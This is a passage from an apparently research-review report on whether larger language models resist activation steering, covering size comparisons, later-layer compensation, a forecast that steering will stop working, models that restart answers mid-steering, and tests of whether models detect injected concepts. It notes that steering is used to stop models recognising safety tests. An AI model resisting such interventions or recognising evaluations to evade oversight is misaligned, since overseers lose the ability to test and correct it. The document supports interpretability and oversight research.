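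A comparison of newer models had a similar result. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four faults, including flattery and unsupported claims. They extracted the steering vectors with four methods and tried ten strengths. Their overall score combined how clearly an answer showed the fault, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was. The smaller model tended to score higher in 14 of the 16 combinations of fault and method. Its advantage was statistically significant in eight combinations, and the larger model's was significant in two. A comparison of two models can't show that size caused the difference, and Deshpande and colleagues don't extend their conclusion beyond OLMo.

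The broadest comparison found wide variation that size did not explain. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors, which replace an activation with one from a prompt with worked examples. Either kind should let a model do a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the accuracy the model had with five examples.

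| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and attention heads, the lengths of their activations and several other features, and found no pattern that explained the failures. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, while results for smaller models were less stable. This is their only hint about the effect of size, and it conflicts with Ali and colleagues' findings.

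The first two rows of the table also show that, with standard settings, many models would have seemed to resist steering when they only needed a different strength or a vector built from more heads. The second row is somewhat generous to steering, since it takes the best result from a large search.

### Evidence that steering strengthens with size

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer, larger models were more steerable across hundreds of concepts. Newer models are also trained differently, so this trend does not isolate the effect of size. The extraction method is unlikely to explain the conflict with the OLMo results. Deshpande and colleagues also used this method, as one of four, and with it the smaller model was more steerable for at least two of the four faults.

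*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) separates the effects of size and training more cleanly by using Pythia, a series of models trained on the same data. Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in the model with 160 million parameters and 9 in the one with 6.9 billion. Steering raised the probability of the target word by an average of 0.011 in the smaller model and 0.037 in the larger one. However, the number of steerable concepts levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters, and all of these models are small by current standards.

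The trend with model size can also depend on the steering method. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) scored steered answers from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed a concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. From Gemma 3 12B to 27B, the score for trained steering vectors rose slightly, from 1.23 to 1.27. The score for a more complex method, which learns edits along four directions at several layers, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Someone who tested only the second method might have concluded that the larger model was resisting.

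The paper's scores for Gemma 2 2B and 9B are not comparable with these, because it used different test questions and much shorter answers for those models. From the 2B model to the 9B model, the score for an ordinary difference in means rose from 0.297 to 0.322 at the earlier of two layers and fell from 0.178 to 0.158 at the later one.

The main evidence on self-representations comes from Li and colleagues, who found that the average steering effect rose with size among the Qwen models. They measured the effect as the change in composite style scores between negative and positive steering, averaged over six properties. The last column gives the number of questions they used when they steered estimated ability.

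| Model | Average effect | Properties with a change of at least 0.10 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.06 | 1 of 6 | 200 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.17 | 2 of 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.18 | 2 of 6 | 16 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109B) | 0.31 | 2 of 6 | not reported |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 4 of 6 | not reported |

The average ignores the sign of each change, so random noise increases it. If steering does nothing, a style score with standard deviation σ, measured on n answers in each condition, will still differ between conditions by about

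0.8 × σ√(2/n)

on average. Going from 200 answers to 16 makes this spurious effect 3.5 times as large, while the reported effect is only about three times as large in the 14B and 30B models as in the 0.6B. The smaller samples could therefore account for that whole rise, assuming that the other properties used the same numbers of questions and that the scores vary about equally in each model. For noise alone to produce 0.47, the 235B sample would have to be only three or four questions. That seems small, but the published figures do not rule it out.

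Ignoring signs also counts changes in the wrong direction as successes. About half of the 14B model's average comes from one property, "being evaluated", whose score moved by 0.50 in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues describe steerability as "dimension-selective, not scale-dependent", meaning that it depends more on the property than on model size.

Potertì and colleagues, who steered models towards professions, report that directions in larger models represented the intended role more clearly. They base this on the test with a meaningless symbol. The share of helpful directions that passed the test rose from 17% at 2B to 30% at 9B in Gemma 2, from 7% at 1B to 17% at 3B in Llama 3.2, and from 6% at 1.8B to 15% at 7B in the older Qwen series.

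The rise appears in all three families and is based on hundreds of directions per model, although directions from neighbouring layers are similar and should not count as independent evidence. But the study measures how readable a direction is, not how much it improves accuracy. A larger model may also describe the symbol more coherently under strong steering, which would help the judge recognise the role.

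Models of similar size can differ as much as models of different sizes. The role vectors of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues worked much better in a 7B Qwen model than in an 8B Llama. But in the experiments by Shih and colleagues, the vector for the right task outperformed all four comparison vectors of equal length in Llama and only one in Qwen. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

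### Why "the same steering" is hard to define

The same α steers a model less strongly when its activations are longer, and larger models can have longer activations. If the typical size of the numbers in an activation stays the same, its length grows with the square root of how many numbers it contains, so an activation of 4,096 numbers is twice as long as one of 1,024. Li and colleagues used vectors of length 1 in every model, so their steering probably became weaker relative to the activations as the models grew. This makes it harder to believe that the effect really rose eightfold.

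Differences in depth also complicate the comparison. Ali and colleagues found that steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model. That leaves 19 of the 7B model's 32 layers after the steering point, and 48 of the 70B model's 80. To leave only 19 in the 70B model, they would have to steer after layer 61, about three quarters of the way through, when the model may already have determined most of its answer. Steering at every layer avoids having to choose a depth but adds the vector more times in a deeper model.

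The quality of the direction also varies with model size. Li and colleagues' probes averaged 63% accuracy in the 0.6B model, 85% in the 14B and almost 100% in the 30B. We can't expect a direction that barely separates the examples to steer well, so a weak effect in the smallest model is little evidence of how that model would respond to a good direction.

Billa estimated how well a concept could be steered using a test that requires no training. The test applies the model's final step, which turns an activation into word probabilities, to the activations at each earlier layer and counts how often the right word is ranked most probable. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, the highest score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well the concept could be steered. In Gemma 2 2B, steering for sequences such as the days of the week had no effect at layer 13 of 26, a common default,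 but worked well at layer 24. A researcher who always steered the middle layer could easily mistake the lack of effect for resistance.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract a vector for one trait from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed. A vector from a further-trained version of the same model did steer the original, so the obstacle was at least partly in the extraction.

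Room for accuracy to change matters as well. *SPARK* (2026) steers Qwen3 models towards internal states that it links to active reasoning. These are its results on GSM8K, the school maths problems:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55.8% | 56.3% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 90.5% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 93.2% | 1.1 | 14% |

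The gain in points roughly doubles with model size, while the share of errors removed grows more than tenfold. Both measures are legitimate, but they support very different claims about scale. On harder problems in symbolic, logical and algorithmic reasoning, where even the 8B model scored 20.1% before steering, steering added 4.7, 5.9 and 6.3 points, in order of increasing model size. Neither set of results shows larger models resisting steering.

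A high starting score can also make a model seem resistant to steering. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering raised accuracy on COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, from 93.4% to 97.8% in Qwen3-30B and from 98.6% to 99.2% in Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller model gained about seven times as many points, but the larger one had only 1.4 points left to gain. The difference is much smaller when measured by the share of errors removed, which was 67% for the smaller model and 43% for the larger one.

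### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would start with several models from one family with the same kind of training. They would extract the steering direction from the same texts in each model, check that it separates new examples about equally well in all of them, and choose the best layer using questions they do not reuse. They would then adjust the steering strength in each model until it had the same effect on a reference task.

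For estimated ability, a suitable reference task is to ask the model whether it could solve a problem, without letting it try. If p is the probability that it answers yes, researchers could choose α for each model so that log(p / (1 − p)) rises by 1. A model that started at 50% would move to 73%, and one that started at 80% would move to 92%. After matching the effect of steering in this way, they would give each model maths problems and measure how its accuracy changed.

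A weakness of this method is that a vector may change a model's statements about itself without changing the signal the model uses for the task. A second comparison should therefore match how much steering disturbs the model in general. Billa measures this disturbance on 50 unrelated prompts with the KL divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged and grows as steering changes them more. He calculates efficiency by dividing the change in the target word's probability by this disturbance.

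Dividing the wanted effect by the KL divergence can mislead when models are steered at different values of α. For small α, the effect usually grows in proportion to α and the KL divergence in proportion to α², so halving α doubles the apparent efficiency of the same vector in the same model. Comparing effects at equal KL divergence is safer. If α = 2 causes a divergence of 0.04 in a small model but only 0.01 in a large one, the large model needs an α of about 4 to reach 0.04.

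Matching by effect is also useful within a single model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that the same steering strength shifts the output more for some concepts than for others, so it sets each concept's strength from a shared target.

The test questions should leave every model room to improve or get worse. One option is to give each model problems that it solves about half the time, and also a common set, because differences between the problems could explain differences between the models. Each model also needs the same number of questions, a full range of steering strengths, and random directions that disturb it as much as the tested direction does. None of these size comparisons did all of this, and none tested whether a self-representation affects accuracy less in larger models at a matched dose.

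If the large model's accuracy still changed less, researchers would need to find out whether later layers had weakened the steering or the model made less use of the estimate. They could first measure the activations' component along the steering direction at each later layer. If the component quickly returned to normal, that would be good evidence of resistance. If it stayed high through the last layer without affecting the answer, the model may not use the direction, although later layers could also be opposing its effect along other directions.

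### Dilution by later computation

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. They compare the vector to a single thought, which affects the outcome of a long train of thought less than that of a short one.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 100, and later layers add enough of their own output to increase the activation's length to 400. The vector is still there, but its length is now 2.5% of the activation's instead of 10%, so after the usual rescaling, the last layers receive it at about a quarter of its original relative strength.

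If dilution explains the size trend, the loss of steering effect should depend on how much the activation grows after the vector is added, and should be about the same for any direction that later layers don't amplify or counteract. Adding the vector again at later layers should restore the effect. Ali and colleagues did not test these predictions. Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer in their main experiments, and the 32B model still did worse than the 7B, which counts against dilution as the full explanation, at least for those two models.

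Ali and colleagues got their best results by steering at 40% of the model's depth. Dilution alone would also favour steering near the end, where little computation remains. The model evidently needs some later layers to turn the vector into a changed answer, so the best layer is probably one that leaves enough of them to do this but not so many that they dilute the vector.

### Compensation by later layers

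Later layers might also counteract a change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, another layer often changes its output to partly make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. The paper also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of whichever word is currently most likely. They could similarly counteract a steering vector that raises the probability of a word.

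*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent self-repair has a simpler explanation than a back-up mechanism that switches on when something goes wrong. The researchers studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict, while other components normally pushed slightly against it. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, this opposition weakened too, which looked like a repair.

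They varied the signal on a scale from +1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither verdict, to −1, its value for a statement with the opposite verdict. The contribution E of a later component followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Here λ is the position on the scale, b is the part that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ is fixed for each component. Components with a negative γ are counterweights, and those with a positive γ are relays, which pass the signal on. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays and 13 showed no reliable response. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. One Gemma component's contribution rose from −2.1 in the normal model to +3.9 under the strongest interventions, so it went from opposing the right verdict to supporting it.

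If counterweights cause the resistance, they should cancel the same fraction of the push at every dose. For example, if a vector shifts the answer by 10 units per unit of dose and counterweights take back 4, the loss is 40% whether the dose is low or high. A mechanism that switched on when it detected tampering would instead leave the effect normal at low doses and reduce it suddenly above some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only for doses between −1 and +1 and levelled off beyond that, so the prediction may fail for the large vectors that many steering experiments use.

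They do not test whether compensation grows with model size, since all four models are about the same size. The 52 counterweights also do not show that opposition outweighs support in these models, because the researchers selected components whose effect on words related to truth was easy to read. In the refusal experiments by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, the MLPs passed on more of the steering effect than they cancelled.

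Researchers could test whether compensation explains a difference in how small and large models respond to steering. They would steer each model while holding selected later components at their unsteered values. If those components had been opposing the vector, its effect would grow. If the effect grew much more in the large model than in the small one, compensation would account for at least part of the difference.

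### Several copies of the same information

A model may hold the same information in several directions. Steering only one would leave the others unchanged, and later layers could still use them. In that case, steering several directions together should have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of steering each one alone.

Ahmad and colleagues found something similar. In the three models with two main neurons, small changes to both at once moved the later components more than the effects of the two separate changes added together. They explain that when they altered only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

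Da Silva and colleagues found another case in Mistral 7B, where a function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included the outputs of 128 attention heads, about a tenth of the total. It kept improving up to 512 heads. Across their models, versions trained further after pretraining benefited more from vectors built from many heads. They suggest this further training may spread information more widely.

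Gemma 4 also seems to have more than one representation of confidence, since two separate confidence directions affect how often it declines to answer a question. Steering only one of them would underestimate how much the model relies on confidence.

Larger models have more layers and longer activation vectors, so they have more room for redundant copies, but none of these studies counted the copies at different model sizes. Researchers could count them by training a probe for a property, removing the direction it finds, and repeating until no new probe works. If redundancy explains resistance, larger models should need more rounds, and steering all the directions together should reduce the difference in resistance between small and large models. Probes may find some directions that the model does not use, so only a reduced difference would be strong evidence.

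### Training that rewards staying on task

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and answer the question at hand, and this training may also teach the models to return to the task when steering distracts them. If so, a chat model should resist steering more than its base model does, and it should resist distracting steering more than helpful steering. Model size would affect resistance only if the training worked better on larger models.

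Comparisons of base and chat models don't support a general effect of chat training on steering. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average after chat training, while task vectors worked worse. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in base models, so that form of compensation does not depend on chat training.

Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. Qwen had 24 natural traits and gpt-oss had 29. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss.

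Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's trained defaults more than on the defaults themselves. However, they steered towards each trait and never away from it. A trait that starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points, so a ceiling effect would produce the same result. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, steering against the behaviour that training had strengthened worked better than steering with it at all three model sizes. This suggests that trained defaults have little room to be strengthened further, rather than that they are hard to reverse.

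Average gains were smaller in gpt-oss than in Qwen for every group of traits. For general personality and style, for instance, the gain was 11.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.4 in Qwen. gpt-oss is larger, but it also comes from a different developer, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to its training. A fairer test of the effect of size would be to give the same chat training to several sizes of one base model and steer each before and after that training.

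A model stays on task most visibly when it abandons a steered answer and starts again. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* reports that larger models did this more often, but calls the evidence for a size trend preliminary.

### The forecast that steering will stop working

A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), argues that steering with a single vector may soon fail in the most capable models. According to the post, steering works only within a range of strengths. The model ignores or recovers from weaker steering, and stronger steering damages its abilities. If models get better at recovering as they grow, the minimum useful strength rises, and no strength will work once that minimum reaches the maximum.

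To test this, the author had Claude steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards answering "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The right answer is a falcon. The vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl/hawk". At each strength, the experiment measured how many answers contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple coding problems. The window was narrower in larger models, and the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

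The author then tried two more questions on the three smallest models, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet. The window was again narrower for the larger models, although the models were unexpectedly easy to steer on the planet question.

The experiment used only five coding problems, so one mistake changes the score by 20 points. Each vector came from a single pair of words. The bird vector also contrasted two wrong answers, so it did nothing specific to make "falcon" less likely.

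A larger model may also be more certain of the fact. To bring the right answer down to 50%, steering has to lower its log-odds by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the starting probability. That is 1.4 for a model that answers "falcon" 80% of the time, and 6.9 for one that does so 99.9% of the time. If both models were equally sensitive to the vector, the second would need steering about five times as strong, which could well damage it. The window would therefore narrow even if no later layer counteracted the vector.

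In the comments, the author suggested a related explanation, that larger models recall facts through stronger mechanisms that span more layers and are harder to override. The author also thought that false facts were probably especially hard to steer towards, and was more concerned by the difference between model sizes than by the failure itself. One commenter attributed the resistance to self-repair. Another wondered whether developers had modified open models for safety reasons in a way that made simple steering fail. The author thought this unlikely for Gemma, which Google releases partly for this kind of research.

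Several commenters attributed the resistance to the steering method. One argued that larger models' activations may form more complicated shapes, so that pushing them in a straight line produces activations that never occur in normal use, and that steering methods could become more sophisticated along with the models. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. This commenter had developed a method that adjusts a model through the structure of its weights, and reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author accepted that better methods might work, but said that safety work would then depend on researchers continuing to find them.

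Resistance to steering matters in practice because developers sometimes use steering to stop a model from recognising a safety test, so that they can see how it would behave in ordinary use. The post notes that such recognition went from a curiosity in early 2024 to a serious obstacle for outside evaluators by early 2026, and suggests that resistance could develop as quickly. This suggestion relies on an analogy between two different abilities, and the measured trends with model size are too inconsistent to predict when resistance might develop.

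The bird experiment is also a poor guide to steering self-representations. As the author says, a model may be harder to steer against a fact it clearly knows than against something it has inferred from weak evidence, such as whether it is being tested. A model's estimate of its chance of solving a new problem is usually similarly uncertain. For a problem it solves about half the time, an accurate estimate would be near 50%, where a moderate push can change it most.

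## Recovery from steering in mid-answer, and detection of steering

Researchers usually have to infer resistance to steering from a weaker effect than they expected, but in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B it is sometimes visible in the text. When steered towards an irrelevant topic, the model occasionally breaks off, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and restarts its answer, although the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this Endogenous Steering Resistance (ESR) in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They count a case only if the model openly restarts and its last attempt is better than its first, so their measure misses cases where later layers counteract the steering without a restart.

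### A probability question steered towards body positions

The experiment used 38 everyday requests, such as explaining how to add fractions, organise a closet or fold a fitted sheet. Without steering, the five models' average scores ranged from 88 to 92 out of 100. For each steered answer, the researchers chose an SAE latent unrelated to the question and added its vector at one layer for every token the model generated. They excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer to that question. Where latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because it is hard to tell when an answer has drifted towards an abstract concept such as polite refusal.

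Weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering produced nonsense, so for each latent the researchers searched for the strength at which the model's first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Few individual attempts scored close to 30, because most either stayed on topic or failed completely. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then divided each answer into attempts and scored them. It could mark a new attempt only where the answer contained an explicit phrase such as "let me try again".

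In one published transcript, McKenzie and colleagues boosted a latent for lists of human body positions in Llama-3.3-70B and asked the model how to calculate probability. The model first said that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how often they felt a "zap", and said this number would be proportional to the probability. After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised for inventing these methods and explained how to count possible outcomes.

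The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still brought in Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the restart had reduced the effect of the steering without removing it.

### How often models recover

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of these restarts improved the answer, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, had rates below 1%. The smallest Gemma restarted only five times in 4,948 answers.

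Steering clearly causes the restarts, since the models produced none in 7,892 answers without it. The result also does not depend on SAE latents. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, the rate was 3.6%, although that is only about ten of 278 answers. Four other judge models agreed with the original judge 90 to 96% of the time on whether an answer contained more than one attempt, and all four ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest.

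ESR recovers only a small part of the score lost to steering. Even if every successful restart raised the score by 75 points, as in the probability example, the average over all steered answers would rise by less than three points. Steered first attempts averaged 26 points, compared with about 90 without steering.

In a separate test of ten steering strengths, the ESR rate peaked at an intermediate strength, slightly below the usual setting. Steering there was strong enough to pull the answer off topic but weak enough for the model to recover. The peak was only 1.0%, because the test used the same strength for every latent and so steered some too hard and others too little. The position of the peak is uncertain, because 1.0% of the roughly 226 answers at each strength is only two or three answers.

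McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. They tested only five models from two families, and just one recovered at a substantial rate. The two Llama models also come from different releases.

The researchers also steered the models at different depths. They steered the 70B model about 41% of the way through, which left some 47 layers to correct the disturbance, and the 8B model at 59%, which left about 13. They chose the earlier layer for the 70B model partly because it produced clearer restarts. Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemma-2-27B rarely restarted when steered 48% of the way through.

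Smaller models might also recover without announcing it. The researchers tried to count such cases with a second judge meant to detect a gradual return to the topic, but it was unreliable. Answers that it rated about 8 out of 10 for recovery received an average of 3.3 from a person who did not know its ratings. The comparison between models therefore covers only restarts that the model announces.

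### Changing the rate of restarts

To look for an internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled Llama-3.3-70B's normal answers to the 38 requests so that each was paired with the wrong question. They found 26 latents whose activity differed between the right and wrong pairings, then set them to zero during steering. The table shows how this and two other changes affected the model.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | ESR rate |
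|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The random latents matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they were active, so disabling just any 26 latents does not explain the fall to 2.8%. The fall is also unlikely to be chance, with a p-value of about 0.006 if we treat the answers as independent. First attempts were no worse than before, which suggests that the selected latents affect whether the model restarts and not how well it answers initially.

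It is less clear what these latents represent. Eighteen were more active when the answer did not match the question, and eight when it did. Their automatically generated labels include hesitation in speech and the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. Most restarts still occurred after the ablation, so other parts of the model must contribute.

A test on 20 new questions adds little evidence. With all 26 latents set to zero, successful restarts fell from 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238. McKenzie and colleagues describe the reductions on these questions as 30 to 45%, but this one is about 24%. A difference of three answers could also easily be chance.

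They also found that the 26 latents were 4.4 times as active just before a restart as in answers that never went off topic. We would expect this of latents chosen partly because they respond to mismatched text. Comparing the latents' activity before restarts with their activity in answers that went off topic and never restarted would show whether it predicts recovery.

The prompt in the last row told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. This prompt made restarts about four times as common, but still only about half of them succeeded. The instruction may have strengthened some internal check, or only made phrases like "wait" more likely.

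Training had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers in which it went off topic, said so and started again. In one, it began explaining how to add fractions and ended up describing Roman aqueducts. They trained Llama only on the text from the acknowledgement onwards, so that it would not learn to go off topic. The steered model restarted more often when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed the same.

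On their project page, McKenzie and colleagues report that this training raised the 8B model's ESR rate from 0.4% to 18.3%, and say that the model learned both when to attempt recovery and how to recover. The results in the paper support only the claim about when to attempt it, because the whole increase came from more attempts. They also caution in the paper that they tested only one training method and did not steer the model during training.

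### What triggers a restart

A model could restart its answer because an internal signal shows that its processing is disturbed, or because it has just read several sentences about standing positions in what should be an explanation of probability. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues turned steering off and gave Llama-3.3-70B the openings of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own answer, so that it had the off-topic text without the disturbance.

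| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model restarted several times as often as the steered one. Reading off-topic text in its own answer is therefore enough to make the model restart, even without detecting steering. If anything, steering hinders recovery, because it makes restarts rarer and causes half of those that occur to fail.

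The steered rate in this table is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early. Both groups used the same questions, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the steered figures are approximate.

### What keeps the answer on topic afterwards

Text could explain the recovery as well as the restart. Once the model has written a few sensible sentences about probability, continuing in the same way is the natural thing for a language model to do, even under steering. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. They compared the relevance of three kinds of text that the model wrote while they steered it:

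| Text before the part being scored | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic text was as long as the passage the model wrote after its restart. It raised the score by about 22 points, while the natural recovery scored about 46 points above the baseline, so recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement.

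McKenzie and colleagues offer three explanations for the other half. An explicit correction may guide what follows better than ordinary on-topic text does, because it identifies the topic to avoid. Restarting may activate internal mechanisms, perhaps including the 26 latents, that keep the answer on topic. Or the model may use the disturbance as information about which direction to suppress.

The way the answers were selected may also explain some of the gap. The 447 answers were chosen because their final attempt scored higher than their first, so the third row contains only recoveries that had already succeeded. The continuations in the other two rows were new and could fail. This selection would widen the gap even if the restart had no special effect. A fairer test would include restarts that had originally failed. It would cut each answer just after the model's statement that it made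 a mistake, generate several new continuations under steering, and include the failures in the average.

### Does a self-representation protect the answer?

ESR protects performance a little, but the evidence that a self-representation is responsible is weak. The 26 latents respond to whether an answer fits its question, which is a fact about the text that an editor could also notice in someone else's work. The unsteered model also restarts, even though its activations haven't been disturbed, so restarting can't require an accurate signal about its internal state.

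The case that self-representations affect performance would be stronger if the model used the disturbance to determine what to suppress, because it would then be using information about its own processing to improve its answer. Researchers could look for a signal that tracks the steering even after the text has returned to the topic, remove it, and see whether the answer drifts again. The 26 latents remain about twice as active as normal after a restart, but residual off-topic content like Snell's law could explain this.

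McKenzie and colleagues compare ESR with attention schema theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who co-wrote the paper. According to the theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it uses a rough model of the arm to control the arm. If a noise draws someone's attention away from a book, this model helps the brain notice the shift and correct it. Steering corresponds to the noise, and the restart corresponds to the return to the book.

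The comparison holds closely only if Llama-3.3-70B represents what it is attending to, in addition to having the attention itself and the text it has written. Damaging that representation should make the model worse at returning to the topic but leave it able to judge whether a given text is off topic. None of the ESR experiments tests this. The prefilled answers show that the text alone can start a correction, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive rather than tight.

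### Can models notice the steering itself?

A more direct approach is to steer a model and ask whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method known as concept injection. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [word]", then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

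An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has just written about amphitheatres for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one answer, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then wrote "wait, that's odd". Lindsey did not count such cases, which resemble ESR in that the visible text can be the evidence that something has gone wrong.

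At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its result. It reported random vectors only when they were about four times as strong, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

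Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, suggest another explanation. A vector for "poetry" may make a model inclined to talk about poetry, which it can do by claiming to have detected a thought about poetry. In their pilot tests on an untrained model, asking for only a one-word yes or no reduced the detection rate. Lindsey had tried to rule this explanation out by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention poetry whether or not it claimed a detection, and it still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials (18%). But that is a small sample, and Thompson and colleagues tested a different model, so neither result settles the matter.

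The evidence that models can detect steering is weaker for smaller models. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to detect steering on yes-or-no questions only because steering made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general.

A model may also carry a signal of steering that it does not report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers denied the injection, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of it, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

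The information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts was present also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits, so the model could only partly distinguish the concepts.

Detecting that something is unusual is also easier than detecting interference with one's own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input text. They conclude that success on these tests reflects general anomaly detection. They argue that a test of introspection should be impossible to pass using only the input, and should require the model to represent its own representations, not merely respond to them.

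Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to useful self-monitoring. He forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. It more often answered that the word was intended if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, but not if he injected it afterwards. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether an output was its own.

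This may help explain why steering makes restarts rarer. When Llama-3.3-70B writes about body positions under steering, its activations also contain that concept, so the text fits the model's apparent intention. Without steering, the same text fits neither the question nor the activations. This explanation is speculative because Lindsey tested different models on a different task. Researchers could test it by giving the unsteered model an off-topic opening and injecting the matching concept only at earlier tokens. If the explanation is right, restarts should be rarer than after injecting an unrelated concept.

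In *LLM Introspection*, a post for Eleos AI Research, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments. He repeated existing tests on a wide range of models, examined how the tests interact with models' trained denials of having mental states, and tried explanations that do not involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Outsiders cannot examine the most promising models directly, so he says researchers inside AI companies should have to show that those models are different.

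### Training models to detect steering

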